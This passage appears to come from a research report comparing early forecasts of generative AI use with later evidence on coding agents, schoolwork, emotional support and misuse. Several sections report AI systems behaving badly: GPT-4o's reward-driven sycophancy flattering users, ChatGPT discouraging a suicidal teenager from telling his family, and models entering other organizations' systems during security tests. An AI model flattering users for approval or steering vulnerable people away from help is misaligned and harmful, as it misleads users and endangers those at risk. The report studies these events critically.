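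In sessions that changed code, software workers reached "verified success" 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. This strict measure requires a favorable judgment from the model and evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. On a looser measure that counts partial success, the two groups scored 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software workers on the strict measure, but Anthropic notes that they may only be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied.

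Knowledge of the subject mattered more. Sessions reached verified success 15% of the time when the model rated the user a novice at the task, and 28–33% of the time when it rated the user intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for other users. Under this rating, an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

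The measure of expertise is partly circular, however, because expertise and success were judged from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes badly may make its user look like a novice. The comparison between occupations is weakened by the fact that lawyers who try a coding agent are probably more technical than most lawyers. Anthropic also does not know whether anyone used the software afterwards.

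If the result holds, Sequoia was right that people would no longer need to know a programming language to get a program written. Instead, the people who do well are those who can describe what the program should do and notice when it does something else, which is not quite the same skill as prompting.

Coding agents still have few users compared with chatbots. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* reports 5 million weekly Codex users, about half a percent of ChatGPT's more than one billion users. Developers are still prominent among them. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use grew faster among people who were not developers, but that individual and business users' work remained concentrated in software. The number of people writing software with AI is still far below a billion, although counts of coding agent users exclude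 people who ask an ordinary chatbot for a spreadsheet formula or a small web page.

Many of the newcomers don't want software. Constellation Research quotes OpenAI as saying that knowledge workers mainly use Codex for reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts, and increasingly for small tools that once required an engineer. Anthropic's users pointed out that Claude Code was a general-purpose agent, and the company turned it into Cowork, a version for people who don't code. Fortune (2026) reports that the team built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. Sequoia had expected consumers to take up programming, but the product that spread furthest beyond programmers was an agent that first became popular for programming.

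Some people code for pleasure. The Claude Code topics that grow most at weekends are AI agent design, automated trading and games. But personal use makes up a smaller share of Claude Code than of Claude's chat service, so the consumer Sequoia had in mind is more often someone at work.

### Old automation scores and new agents

If agents are spreading to other occupations, earlier research on automation might have identified which ones. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) tested this in *Who Delegates to AI?* using "skills", files that give an agent instructions for a recurring job. They collected about 888,000 work-related skills from public GitHub projects and measured how closely each one resembled nearly 18,000 task descriptions in O\*NET. An occupation's score is the average resemblance across its tasks, weighted by importance.

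Computer programmers came first, followed by software testers and management analysts. Oral surgeons came last, and roofers were also near the bottom. Lee and colleagues then compared the upper half of the ranking with the occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated at high risk of computerization in a well-known estimate that predates large language models. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of occupations in both groups by the number in at least one:

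J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result was 0.33. Lee and colleagues conclude that the two groups are largely distinct, but the result supports only the weaker claim that they are roughly unrelated. If two unrelated measures each marked half of all occupations, a quarter would fall in both groups and three-quarters in at least one, which gives 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33. The older risk scores therefore have almost no correlation, positive or negative, with where agents are now spreading. Tire builders and technical writers both had high risk scores, for example, but only the writers' tasks resemble what people build agents to do.

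The 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Those raters asked specifically about language models, whereas Frey and Osborne estimated the reach of earlier technology.

The score that Lee and colleagues call an index of adoption measures only how closely the wording of a job's tasks resembles files that mostly technical people chose to publish. A management analyst's tasks may score highly because programmers write skills about planning and documentation, even if few analysts have ever used an agent. The score's correlation with Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure was only 0.26.

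### How the forecasts did

The forecasts included programming but gave it too little weight. Readers of a list that placed code among eight uses, between screenwriting and art, would not have guessed that it could make up half of a marketplace's traffic three years later.

Sequoia's forecast of the product was closer. It expected AI companies to begin inside existing applications and later try to replace them with new ways of working, which fairly describes the path from an editor extension to a coding agent. But its 2022 essay described steadily better drafts for a person to finish. It did not describe a system that runs its own draft, reads the errors and corrects them, the ability that let people stop supervising each step.

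Professionals were the main users, as the first of Sequoia's two claims implied, and a16z's caution about newcomers held up for at least the first few years. GitHub's modest prediction that Copilot's share would rise was correct. The larger claims had no dates, so nobody can yet say that the forecast of a billion developers has failed.

The 2022 essay treated the consequences mainly as a gain in productivity, mentioned copyright, costs, and trust and safety in one line as open questions, and did not mention security. But a model that can follow what a program does can also find flaws that an attacker would exploit. It can find them faster than people can repair them, because maintainers have to confirm each flaw, change the code without breaking anything else, and get users to install the update.

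Agents brought a second risk that Copilot's early users did not face, because an agent runs commands, while a suggested line does nothing until a programmer accepts it. By April 2026, about a fifth of Claude Code sessions were for operating software rather than writing it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their models had entered other organizations' real systems during security tests.

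## Schoolwork

Schoolwork was missing from Sequoia's eight applications and from the four business functions that McKinsey put first. The people who forecast it were mostly teachers. Within days of ChatGPT's release, and in one case months before it, they said that students would have AI write their essays.

### Essays for pennies

Mike Sharples, a British professor, was looking for ways to promote a book on computers as creative writers when he realized that students could use AI story generators for their essays (Sharples, 2022). He had GPT-3 write an essay and then review it. The review missed a fake reference and a made-up research study in the essay. In a blog post for LSE (2022), Sharples predicted that students would have AI write their assignments and teachers would have AI mark them, and concluded that nobody would learn or gain from this.

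In July 2022, Sharples and Pérez y Pérez noted in *Original essays written in seconds* that generative AI, unlike most products sold to schools, was a tool for students. It cost pennies and was already online. By then, a student in New Zealand had told a campus newspaper about using AI to write papers. The student considered it similar to a spell-checker, because the university's rules only forbade having somebody else do the work.

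The release of ChatGPT brought the same point to a much larger audience. Six days later, The Atlantic published *The College Essay Is Dead*, in which Marche (2022) gave a paragraph of Sharples's GPT-3 essay a B+. The article quoted Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto, who had told fellow teachers, "You can no longer give take-home exams/homework". *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution* (2022), which appeared the same month, reported that essays AI wrote in seconds could earn a First, the top class of mark, in a university physics module and get past plagiarism software.

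Stephen Marche, a former Shakespeare professor, also predicted that students would need two years to figure out the technology, professors three more to notice, and administrators another five to decide what to do about it. Few forecasts from the period were this specific. The first two stages took far less time than he predicted.

### School bans and detection software

New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 after schools asked it to, according to Government Technology. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reports that the department cited harm to learning and inaccurate content as its reasons. Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked the site.

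New York City's block on ChatGPT covered only the education department's own devices and networks, so a student with a phone could get around it. It lasted less than six months. In May 2023 David Banks, the head of the school system, wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. He promised teachers examples and a toolkit for using AI in class.

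Ordinary plagiarism software looks for passages that match existing documents, and a newly generated essay has none, so schools also turned to software that estimates from a text's wording whether a model wrote it. Sharples had expected this response too, telling The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, in 2022 that such tools were unlikely to succeed.

Even a fairly accurate AI detector flags some honest students' work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI wrote 120 of 1,000 essays, and that a detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 96 AI essays and about 18 honest ones, so roughly one flag in six would be wrong. A teacher can check a copied passage against its source but has no comparable way to confirm a detector's result. In a 2026 British survey, the risk of being accused of cheating was among the most common reasons students chose for using AI less,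 although fewer chose it than a year earlier.

### How much schoolwork involves a chatbot

Chatterji and colleagues classified 10.2% of ChatGPT messages in 2025 as tutoring and teaching, or more than 260 million a day. The category includes messages from adults learning for their own reasons, but not requests for a finished essay, which count as writing. The sample excludes education accounts and users who say they are under 18.

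Better evidence that much of this is schoolwork is that tutoring messages rise and fall with the school year. ChatGPT's growth first faltered in the summer of 2023, and the AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that its use was starting to look seasonal, unlike internet use. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) and *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) examined the full chat histories of 36 American undergraduates. The first has records going back to December 2022, so at least some of these students started within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The second shows activity dropping during spring break, summer and the winter holidays.

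OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that US messages about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week in term time and climb on Sunday evenings. In summer they stay above 180 million a week, about two-fifths of the peak. Summer courses and messages that the classifier mislabels year-round could account for some of the summer total.

*How People Use ChatGPT* studied chat histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that coursework made up about a fifth of conversations, roughly as much as paid work. The donors were online gig workers, many of them students, so the share is probably lower among users in general.

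*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 from the fall of 2025. In the survey, 54% said they had ever used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. Ten percent did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some, and 23% did a little. Pew's earlier figures were 13% in 2023 and 26% in 2024 (The New York Times, *More Than Half of Teens Use Chatbots for Schoolwork*, 2026). Those surveys asked only about ChatGPT, so some of the increase from 26% to 54% may come from the broader question.

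Nearly all British undergraduates use generative AI for schoolwork. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of 1,054 full-time students had used it for assessed work. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) had found a rise from 53% to 88% in a year. HEPI, a higher education think tank, publishes the surveys, and their sponsor, Kortext, sells study software that uses AI.

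### Explaining and submitting

The survey asked students which activities on a list they had "ever done" with generative AI when preparing assessed work. Its headline figure of 94% includes many activities that most teachers would allow, so it does not mean that nearly every student cheats.

| Use in preparing assessed work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI explain concepts | 36% | 58% | 61% |
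| Had AI generate text, then edited it before including it | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Included AI-generated text directly | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| None of the listed uses | 47% | 11% | 6% |

About five times as many students had used AI for explanations as had pasted its text directly into their work. The share who had pasted text quadrupled in two years, and the use of a different polling company in 2024 can hardly explain so large a rise. The question covers any past use, so a student who pasted one paragraph in their first year counts the same as one who pastes text every week. Some of the 12% who had pasted text may have been following the rules, since 15% of students considered direct inclusion acceptable.

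The American teenagers reported a similar mix. Forty-eight percent had used a chatbot to research a topic for school, 43% to solve a math problem and 35% to edit something they had written. The math item is ambiguous because it covers both getting a worked explanation and copying an answer.

Claude's logs contain more finished work than the surveys suggest. In mid-2026, Anthropic found that coursework conversations most often produced documents and reports (21%), followed by explanations (20%), educational materials (11%) and academic papers (6%). Documents and papers, which a student could hand in, together outnumber explanations. But some of the documents may be revision notes, and Anthropic's reading-level data suggest that many people who ask for academic papers already have a draft.

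Long exchanges are another hint that students do more than copy answers. *AI in the Wild* (2026) collected the chat logs that students submitted with their university assignments. In a course on Fourier analysis, a branch of mathematics, 269 students submitted 602 logs. The valid ones averaged 9.3 turns, while copying an answer takes one or two. However, the number of turns varied widely, and the students knew that somebody would read the logs.

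Whether students cheat more overall than they did before ChatGPT is harder to establish. Pew's questions about AI and schoolwork go back only to 2023 and HEPI's survey to 2024, so neither has a baseline from before ChatGPT. Some students already copied from friends or bought essays. A 2022 study by Curtis and colleagues, included in a reference list from the British university-teaching charity Advance HE, tried to measure how many Australian students paid for assignments. A student who used to buy essays and now generates them raises the count of AI cheating but not the total amount of cheating.

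Pew asked teenagers how often, as far as they know, students at their school use chatbots to cheat, and 59 percent said at least somewhat often. This measures how visible cheating is, and a whole class can know about a few students who cheat every week. The result is equally consistent with a large rise in cheating and a modest one that everybody has heard about.

In Harvard Gazette's *The fear*, David Deming interprets the ChatGPT data to mean that students and workers are not handing over their assignments wholesale. The sample includes no minors, so it provides little evidence about high schools.

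### A trial in a Turkish high school

The forecasters worried mainly about cheating, but AI help can also reduce learning when a teacher permits it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with nearly a thousand students in math classes at a Turkish high school in fall 2023. The students practiced problems and then took an exam without help.

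The researchers randomly assigned classes to three groups for the practice sessions. One group used GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions, written with teachers' input, to give hints without revealing the answer. The control group had only its usual course materials.

On the practice problems, GPT Base students scored 48% better than the control group and GPT Tutor students 127% better. On the exam, GPT Base students scored 17% worse than the control group. GPT Tutor students did about as well as the control group, so the exam gave no evidence that they had learned more.

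The researchers' explanation, in Knowledge at Wharton, is that the GPT Base students depended on the software to solve the problems and did not learn the underlying concepts well enough. Deming accepts the result but, in the newsletter post *Using generative AI to learn is like Odysseus untying himself*, also cites more encouraging evidence from Mindspark, a program that adapts lessons to each student. Researchers estimate that it raised achievement per unit of learning time by 50–66%. Deming therefore thinks personalized teaching by computer can work well, but also thinks AI makes it easy for students to get distracted or let the machine do the thinking.

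Deming's reply is compatible with the trial, since GPT Tutor's limits removed most of the harm. Any disagreement is about what to expect from students who choose their own tools. A student using an ordinary chatbot at home is in much the same position as the GPT Base group, unless they ask for hints rather than answers. The trial covered one subject in one school and used a model that is now three years old. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but students then have less reason to check its answers.

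Stephenson and Armstrong's report includes a case study of British medical students with a similar result. According to The Decoder, the students who relied on AI without feedback from people performed worst and felt most confident. If this pattern is general, students' own reports are a poor guide to how much they learn, and the 49% of British undergraduates who believe that AI has improved their student experience may not be learning more.

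### Why the teachers were right

Teachers could check their forecast before publishing it because they were the ones who received the work. Sharples asked GPT-3 for an essay, and the physics study had generated essays marked like real ones. The raters behind the 2023 exposure scores had to guess whether the recipient of a piece of work would notice the model's help.

Students also already had a need for ChatGPT, because they had assignments due every week. It required no contract with the school, no connection to school records and no training, so a student could decide alone to use it at home. New York's education department could not stop its students from doing so because it controlled only the network inside school buildings. By contrast, a clinic that wants a model to handle drug refills needs approval from several people, any of whom can stop it.

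The forecasters were less accurate about what students would use AI for. They wrote about essays, but the most common uses were explanation and research, and many younger students bring math problems. Marche's timetable was too slow for students and for the first official reactions, but perhaps not for the last stage. In late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 37% of British undergraduates agreed that their institution encouraged them to use AI and 36% disagreed, so many universities had not settled on a message.

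Bryan's claim that teachers could no longer set homework was premature in 2022, when most students had never used a chatbot, but some teachers have since stopped setting it. Nearly two-thirds of British undergraduates say assessment has changed significantly in response to AI, and The 74's *The end of homework* (2026) reports that teachers across the United States are reconsidering homework or giving it up because students use AI to do it.

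## Everyday advice, emotional support and companionship

Teachers warned that students would use chatbots for schoolwork, but few people forecast the other uses outside paid work. The lists of uses that investors, consultants and economists drew up had no category for questions about a rash, a broken boiler or a quarrel with a sister. Yet by 2025 most of the messages people sent to ChatGPT were personal requests.

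### The shift away from work

eDiscovery Today's summary of the 2025 usage study gives the daily totals. People sent ChatGPT 238 million non-work messages a day in June 2024 and 1.91 billion a year later, and the share of such messages rose from 53% to 73%. Personal messages accounted for more than three-quarters of all growth that year.

Non-work use could have grown because new users arrived with more personal interests or because existing users changed what they asked. Deming grouped people by when they had signed up and reports in the newsletter Forked Lightning that more than two-thirds of the growth happened within these groups, not through the arrival of new ones. People asked about more personal things the longer they stayed.

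Part of this change may come from which accounts OpenAI counts. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads*, people who did office work on their own accounts often persuaded their employers to buy business accounts, which the study left out. When someone's work messages move to a business account, the personal share on the old account rises even if that person sends no more personal messages than before. But this can't explain an eightfold rise in the number of personal messages.

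Newer data also suggest that people discover uses as they go. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which covers accounts opened since October 2025, reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task, though this is weaker evidence because it is a running total, which cannot fall.

In the latest edition of Signals, which now samples a million messages a month, non-work use made up 67.8% of messages in September 2026, according to Rijo. That share has risen by 19 points since July 2024. It is not comparable with the 73% for June 2025, because OpenAI has since recalculated the series.

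Most of these messages are practical rather than intimate, and practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. Rijo reports that the share of adults' messages sent by people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% in July 2024 to 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. Even a careful survey of ChatGPT's first users would have missed much of this, because different people joined later and the early users changed their habits.

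### Early warnings about attachment

A few people, including some OpenAI employees, expected users to turn to chatbots for comfort. In 2020 those employees were watching Replika, a companion app that ran on the company's model. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

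Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought letting Replika use the model was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

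Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind raised similar concerns in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They warned that people may overestimate a system that talks like a person and rely on it too much. Users might also confide in it, which would give others a way to exploit their trust.

Forecasters could also have learned from a second product, Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters or imitations of famous people. The start-up behind it, founded by two former Google engineers, opened the service to the public in September 2022, the month of Sequoia's essay. The early warnings described who was at risk and why, but not how many people would use chatbots this way.

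### First place, ten percent or two percent

Therapy and companionship rose from second place to first in the Harvard Business Review's April 2025 ranking of generative AI uses, which drew on articles and a year of Reddit and Quora posts. Punya Mishra's blog post *Artificial Intimacy* (2025) interpreted the ranking as a clear shift from technical tool to emotional companion.

Five months later Deming replied, "That's not true at all in our data." The nearest category in the ChatGPT study, relationships and personal reflection, made up 1.9% of messages. Then the Washington Post analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through share links. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT has problems saying no* reported that people talked about their emotions in about 10% of them.

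In June 2025, Anthropic counted "affective" conversations with Claude, meaning personal exchanges that people begin out of an emotional or psychological need. The category covers interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship, and sexual or romantic role-play. The sample contained 4,459,238 conversations, according to the study's appendix. A later Anthropic analysis of a million conversations looked for people who wanted advice about their own lives, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner. University of Michigan LSA's *People are asking AI models for life advice* is about this later analysis.

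| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review | Themes in online posts | First place |
| Washington Post | Shared ChatGPT conversations that touch on emotions | About 10% |
| University of Michigan LSA | Claude conversations seeking personal advice | About 6% |
| Anthropic | Affective Claude conversations | 2.9% |
| Forked Lightning | ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
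| United Nations University | ChatGPT messages for games and role-play | 0.4% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A ranking doesn't show each use's percentage of the total, so the top use on a long list can still be a small part of overall use, and people rarely post about routine uses. The Post's sample has a related problem, because users chose which chats to share. Few people share a request to shorten an email, but many would also hesitate to share a conversation about their divorce, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

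Counting conversations instead of messages could explain much of the remaining difference. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that people hold 100 conversations of ten messages each, and that in ten of them the user spends two messages on a feeling before returning to another task. Then 10% of conversations touch on emotions, but only 2% of messages do (20 of 1,000).

Estimates of emotional use also depend on definitions. OpenAI gives each message a single topic, so a request to reword a text to a former partner is likely to count as writing. Anthropic's 6% includes questions that need not be emotional. Of the advice conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers and only 12% about relationships, so relationship advice made up about 0.7% of all conversations. OpenAI also classified 11% of messages as "expressing", which could be mistaken for a much higher estimate of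 emotional use. But that label covers play and exploration as well as personal reflection, and the classifier in the four-country study often misapplied it.

Companionship in the narrow sense is rare on Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic found that companionship and role-play together made up under 0.5% of Claude conversations, close to the 0.4% for games and role-play on ChatGPT. These figures exclude Replika and Character.AI, which people use for companionship, and the role-play that makes up much of the token traffic on OpenRouter. The ChatGPT figure also excludes users who said they were minors.

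The Harvard Business Review ranking was therefore a poor guide to the share of use, but a small share can still be a large amount. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so relationships and personal reflection came to

0.019 × 2.5 billion ≈ 47 million messages a day

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* lists the idea that AI is becoming a therapist and companion among its "myths". That is fair for the typical user, but it doesn't make the use unimportant. If each person who raised such matters sent ten messages about them, nearly five million people did so every day.

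### A four-week trial

Counts of conversations don't show whether those conversations help or harm anyone. OpenAI began to study these effects after May 2024, when it introduced a more human-sounding voice for ChatGPT. Outside testers had started thanking the chatbot more often and had told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The company worked with the MIT Media Lab on two studies, published in March 2025.

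For *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than four million conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. According to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary of this study and another, much of the data came from about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, whom the researchers followed for three months. The software looked for broad patterns such as loneliness and dependence, and for 20 more specific signs, such as the use of pet names. OpenAI concluded that emotional engagement was rare, and that even among heavy users it was concentrated in a small group.

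The other study was a preregistered randomized trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

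MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration* reports mixed effects from the chat mode and conversation type participants were assigned. Voice seemed somewhat better than text for people who used it briefly, but the advantage faded with heavy use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. The clearest pattern was that people in every group who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study.

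That last result doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without a chatbot. People who sign up for a study may also differ from people who go looking for a companion. The trial did rule out the theory that a human-sounding voice was the main danger.

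### The April 2025 update

A month after the two studies came out, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered its users. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In 2021 a researcher had warned that training could produce models that "single-mindedly pursue human approval". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the flawed version came about.

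OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then has the model respond to prompts, scores the responses with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

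An invented example shows why adding a reasonable signal can change the outcome. A user asks about a business idea, a café that serves soggy cereal. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight *w*, the totals are

frank: 0.8 + 0.4*w*
flattering: 0.5 + 0.9*w*

The frank reply scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.6. Above that, training pushes the model toward flattery, although no one has asked for it and the main signal has not changed. OpenAI similarly believes that the update's changes, which each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

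OpenAI then ran automated evaluations of the candidates, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users a new version and comparing their behavior with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

People who tried the model by hand were less happy with it. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too much. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the testers' unease against good quantitative results, and it gave more weight to the results.

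OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one of them mockingly proposed the soggy cereal café, the chatbot replied that it "has potential". On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The rollback did not solve the problem, because OpenAI restored one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. That version remained the default until August. In March, before the HH update, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

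OpenAI's tests reflected its assumptions about how people would use its models. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In its explanation, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier, and that "At the time, this wasn't a primary focus." OpenAI employees had debated emotional reliance on its models in 2020, so the company had less excuse than that sentence suggests.

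User ratings will probably keep pushing models toward flattery. Stanford researchers asked more than 1,000 volunteers to discuss real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of which the researchers had modified to be less agreeable. Volunteers who received flattering answers felt more justified in their behavior and were less willing to make up after an argument. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that the volunteers also trusted the flattering chatbots more.

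### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Until 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave the company's first estimates of how common such signs were. Platformer used OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users to convert these rates into numbers of people. The last column applies the same rates to the 1.2 billion weekly users of late 2026.

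| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Of 800 million | Of 1.2 billion, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows cannot be added together because one person may show several signs. The last column is only an illustration, because OpenAI has since changed its models and the rates may have changed with them.

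Like other estimates of rare uses, these are sensitive to false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.03% of users for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for more than two-fifths of OpenAI's 0.07% estimate. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may instead be understating the risk, because by some estimates 5–15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But that range describes a lasting vulnerability, while OpenAI counted visible signs in a single week.

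The estimates also do not establish causes. According to Platformer, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in danger. The important question is whether the chatbot makes things better or worse for them, which the counts do not measure.

### Lawsuits, product changes and rules

Individual cases are the main evidence that chatbots have made things worse for some people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to the chatbot about suicide the following March. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April 2025.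 His parents sued OpenAI in August, and by November the company faced five wrongful death suits.

The Raines later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had shortened safety testing and relaxed its protections to keep users engaged. Those are allegations, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes plans to make them work reliably throughout long conversations and from one conversation to the next. This matters because the people in the reported cases often talked to ChatGPT for hours a day.

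In August 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break, and its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said that ChatGPT should help users think through a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o that month, was less flattering and pushed back against delusions. More than 170 mental health experts advised on another update in October, after which OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

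It is hard to judge how much safer this made users. The company's experts disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether a response was desirable. OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance, but its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* notes that the company built them from hard cases, so their error rates don't describe ordinary conversations. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but found that it still couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long exchange.

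Some users complained that they had lost a friend, and in October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT could be friendlier again and that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it. The same month Nick Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and shared a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In August 2025 OpenAI had written that its goal was not to hold people's attention. OpenAI now sells advertising on its Free and Go plans, and Rijo reports that about three-quarters of requests on the Free plan are personal.

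Companion apps have faced similar pressure. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued Character.AI, and a year later the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. In January 2026 it agreed to settle that case and several others. A California law that took effect the same month requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine, at least every three hours, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

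### What the warnings got right

The commercial forecasts had no category for everyday personal advice, which is by far the larger part of non-work use, or for emotional support. Weidinger and colleagues, and the researchers who studied Replika, did foresee that users would become attached to chatbots, and this has happened.

The early forecasts were less accurate about the product. In 2020, OpenAI debated an app that sold companionship and responded by restricting what outside developers could build. But much of the trouble in 2025 came through OpenAI's own general assistant. A ban on companion apps would not have reached these users, who were also harder to identify than Replika's because many had signed up for something else and turned to personal matters later.

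The warnings gave no estimate of scale or timing, and the best-known later claim about them was wrong. Therapy and companionship have never been the main use of a general chatbot in any published log. The harm matters even so, and a forecast that a small fraction of users would become dependent would have been alarming if it had assumed a realistic number of users. Such a forecast was hard to make in 2021, when nobody expected a single chatbot to have hundreds of millions of users within three years.

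The warnings were most accurate about consequences. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Earlier warnings had covered users' dependence, the model's bad answers about suicide and its tendency to please people. It is unclear how much of the distress among ChatGPT's users the chatbot causes, and finding out would require comparing them with similar people who don't use a chatbot.

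## Disinformation and other misuse

OpenAI's investigators looked for propagandists in the years when they were not looking for users in distress. The company was worried about propaganda before it had a product to sell. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages, but withheld the full version because it was concerned about misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money.

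OpenAI reasoned that a program able to write plausible news articles would make fake content cheaper, along with the campaigns that depend on it. The company released GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, to study the effects of each. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI*, it found no malicious use of the versions then available and knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. Some of those groups were also withholding their models. The absence of misuse could therefore have reflected developers' caution as easily as a lack of interest, and much of the later evidence is ambiguous in the same way.

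### Why cheap text seemed dangerous

The fullest version of the argument appeared in January 2023 in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues at Georgetown University, Stanford and OpenAI. The paper studied influence operations, which are covert or deceptive attempts to sway an audience's opinions. The researchers had consulted 30 experts at a workshop in October 2021.

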